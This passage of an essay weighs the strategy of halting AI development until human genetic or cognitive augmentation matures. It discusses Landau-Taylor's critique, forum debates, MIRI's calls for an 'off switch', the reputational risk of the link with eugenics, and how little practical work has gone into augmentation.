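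Other AI projects were much more likely than augmentation to have crowded out AFFINE. The same fund supported Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, in 2025, but most of that round's money went to AI work. People inside MIRI also disagreed about whether agent foundations was a poor investment. Duncan Sabien, an employee speaking only for himself, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with a lot of good research.

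### What a halt is for

The political version of the objection concerns the message. Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics and has long been close to the rationalist community, came close to arguing the opposite. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), he argued that people who want to slow AI down can't explain why going slower would lead to better decisions. He allowed one exception, Yudkowsky's plan to wait for augmentation.

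Landau-Taylor thinks the American government has been getting less competent, so a delay of five or ten years could easily leave AGI in worse hands. He also expects that if campaigners persuade the government that AI is supremely important, it will develop AI for the military instead of stopping it. He thinks Yudkowsky's plan is bad too. His deliberately overoptimistic estimate is a fifty-year ban, with 25 years to develop the technology and another 25 for the children to grow up and start careers. He thinks a century or several is more likely. He sees no reason why greater intelligence would bring the humility Yudkowsky wants, and he thinks the plan comes nowhere near justifying worldwide surveillance of computers. But he calls the argument "locally valid", because if every premise were true, the plan would help with the problem it is meant to solve. He thinks no other political proposal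 against unaligned AGI meets that standard.

He was wrong to suggest that only Yudkowsky held this view. MIRI's strategy update had attributed it to Soares a year earlier, Benson-Tilsen had published his *Overview* in 2024, and Dai had proposed something similar in 2011. But the mistake is understandable, because Yudkowsky had said that the plan was "not being emphasized very hard in current messaging".

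Some people want a halt or slowdown for other reasons. In a discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought that plans like Yudkowsky's were laughably unlikely to happen soon, but still wanted to slow AI. The commenter argued that dangerous systems would probably cause plenty of damage before one could wipe out humanity, and that slower progress would leave more time to respond to each warning and correct mistakes. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of warning the commenter had in mind, and OpenAI paused some training afterwards. This approach doesn't depend on making people smarter or improving government, as long as the government can learn from a visible disaster. It doesn't work for Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect no chance to recover from the first serious mistake with a superintelligence.

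Augmentation therefore gives a halt a purpose and a rough end point, which pessimists otherwise lack, since "until we understand more" could mean anything. But it also makes the halt much longer and relies on institutions to enforce it for decades, so Landau-Taylor's worry about declining governments applies to it more than to a short pause.

MIRI's official wording avoided committing to augmentation. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI hoped for a halt "long enough for the world to find some realistic path forward". In its strategy update, it wanted the halt to last until humanity's knowledge had changed drastically and developers could keep powerful systems out of malicious or careless hands. If governments weren't yet willing to halt AI, MIRI wanted them to have an "off switch" as a fallback, meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project later. None of these requests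 depends on anyone becoming smarter. The vagueness is open to Landau-Taylor's complaint, but it lets people support a halt without agreeing on what should follow.

People who replied to MIRI's strategy update on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed widely. One opposed both AI and transhumanism, and thought people should accept their biological limits, stop most technological progress and concentrate on social harmony. Another wanted to pause AI, regulate it heavily and stigmatise it morally, but hoped research on longevity and space would continue, and thought betting on cognitive enhancement was not a winning strategy. A third also preferred a moratorium to anything else, but would have included research on brain emulation in the plan. A campaign that presented augmentation as the purpose of halting AI would probably lose the person who rejects transhumanism and might irritate the one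 who wants to stigmatise AI.

But a campaign with no account of the future could also struggle to win support. Another commenter warned that it would be hard to persuade people to live "essentially a 20th century life" so that others could make progress long after they were dead. The prospect of augmentation could make this easier, especially if its supporters emphasised health. Yudkowsky and Soares now describe augmentation but ask people to agree only to the halt. This is probably the best compromise, although opponents can still treat the two as one package.

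### The association with eugenics

A small project could harm a large movement only by damaging the movement's reputation, because that kind of harm doesn't depend on how much anyone spends. A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter wrote that "genetic enhancement is a radioactive topic" and worried that people were promoting it with as little thought for its social effects as they had once given to those of social media.

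The objection was sharper on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader of *New cause area* pointed out that members had already discussed the subject many times, often very controversially, and linked to two critical articles about those discussions on the blog Reflective Altruism. The reader thought members had written more than enough about it and that Benson-Tilsen's post added little. The reader said a better post would have engaged with the earlier debates while "treading very carefully" around the effect of discussing eugenics on a forum that wants to be welcoming.

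Benson-Tilsen replied that this was fair. He said he had written the post quickly to reach out to effective altruists, and he guessed that the more substantial essays it linked to had been missing from the earlier discussions. This answers the complaint that he had nothing new to contribute, but it does little about the downside of raising the subject, because readers put off by the topic will leave before reaching the links.

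He is careful about language elsewhere. He told GeneSmith that "superbabies" was a mildly toxic term because it suggests that the children are a separate category, that they are products, and that everyone agrees on what is good. GeneSmith's essay kept the word in its title, and journalists picked it up. Supporters of augmentation can't control each other's vocabulary, and people campaigning for a halt have even less control over it.

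The summit organisers' rule that reprogenetics is not for reducing AI risk might protect both sides. The organisers can tell parents that nobody wants to use their children, and people in AI policy can truthfully say that reprogenetics is not their project. But the separation is hard to maintain when the same person runs the project, asks donors for money to reduce AI risk and advises an AI-risk donor on enhancement grants.

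The size of the damage is unclear. The complaint on the forum was about keeping the forum welcoming and inclusive, which has little to do with negotiations over AI. A legislator who would support a halt has no obvious reason to drop it because some supporters also favour gene editing. Opponents could still use the connection to make the campaign look sinister. Landau-Taylor's essay mentions genetics only briefly, but it already treats the wait for augmentation as the oddest part of Yudkowsky's thinking. The connection seems to pose a real risk to the campaign, but a smaller one than the campaign's main demand, which is already radical.

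### Hope without much work

Augmentation got a large share of attention in one part of the community. When MIRI published its strategy update, Yudkowsky had a question on Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts, about what the reason would be if AGI turned out all right. The leading answer was that humanity would coordinate to prevent powerful AGI for long enough to develop augmentation, uploading or some other way past humanity's present fragility. The people who bet on Yudkowsky's questions are not a random sample of alignment researchers, and the answer reflects only what they expected if things went well. It also combines a halt with several technologies, so we can't tell from it how much hope they placed in any one of them. Still, it suggests that Yudkowsky's plan was not eccentric among his readers.

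The person who brought up this market had also asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether mind uploading would happen before AGI, and forecasters gave it a 1% chance. The person found the two results grim together, because the most likely way to survive seemed to include something that almost nobody expected in time. They had asked MIRI how people should divide their extra effort between a halt and augmentation. One reason to put all of it into a halt was that AI systems built shortly before the halt might later help with the biology.

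The questioner answered that somebody should start building a field now, so that trained researchers would be ready to use a halt that turned out to be short or fragile. If the halt lasted indefinitely, there would be time to build the field from nothing. The argument is stronger for reprogenetics, because even a fairly long halt could end before the children grow up. A commenter who favoured a halt replied that serious enhancement was many decades away and dangerous AI probably only a few years away.

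Others had noticed that little work was being done on augmentation despite the hopes for it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, somebody asked whether any group in the movement was funding augmentation in adults, which seemed useful for every cause that needs more research. A reply pointed to deworming and malaria programmes, which get some of their benefits by raising adult IQ, but the questioner had meant "the weird risky hardcore projects".

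LessWrong was more receptive. The editor who featured *How to Make Superbabies* wrote that genetically enhanced humans were their best guess for how humanity would reach safety, possibly with a coordinated slowdown. Readers who were persuaded had little to act on. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* offered a few lines of career advice. He said that very wealthy people could fund projects, and that people who were young and smart, or expert in stem cells, reproductive biology, biotechnology or brain interfaces, could work on them. He told everyone else to think hard, in case he had missed something.

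Most alignment researchers are computer scientists or mathematicians, so they fall into his last group unless they are young enough to retrain. This limits how many people augmentation can draw away from alignment, even when its arguments persuade them. A biologist who takes up augmentation is probably leaving medicine or agriculture, so AI safety loses nothing. The two causes do compete for students who haven't yet chosen a subject, and those students would have to decide at about twenty whether today's alignment researchers are likely to fail.
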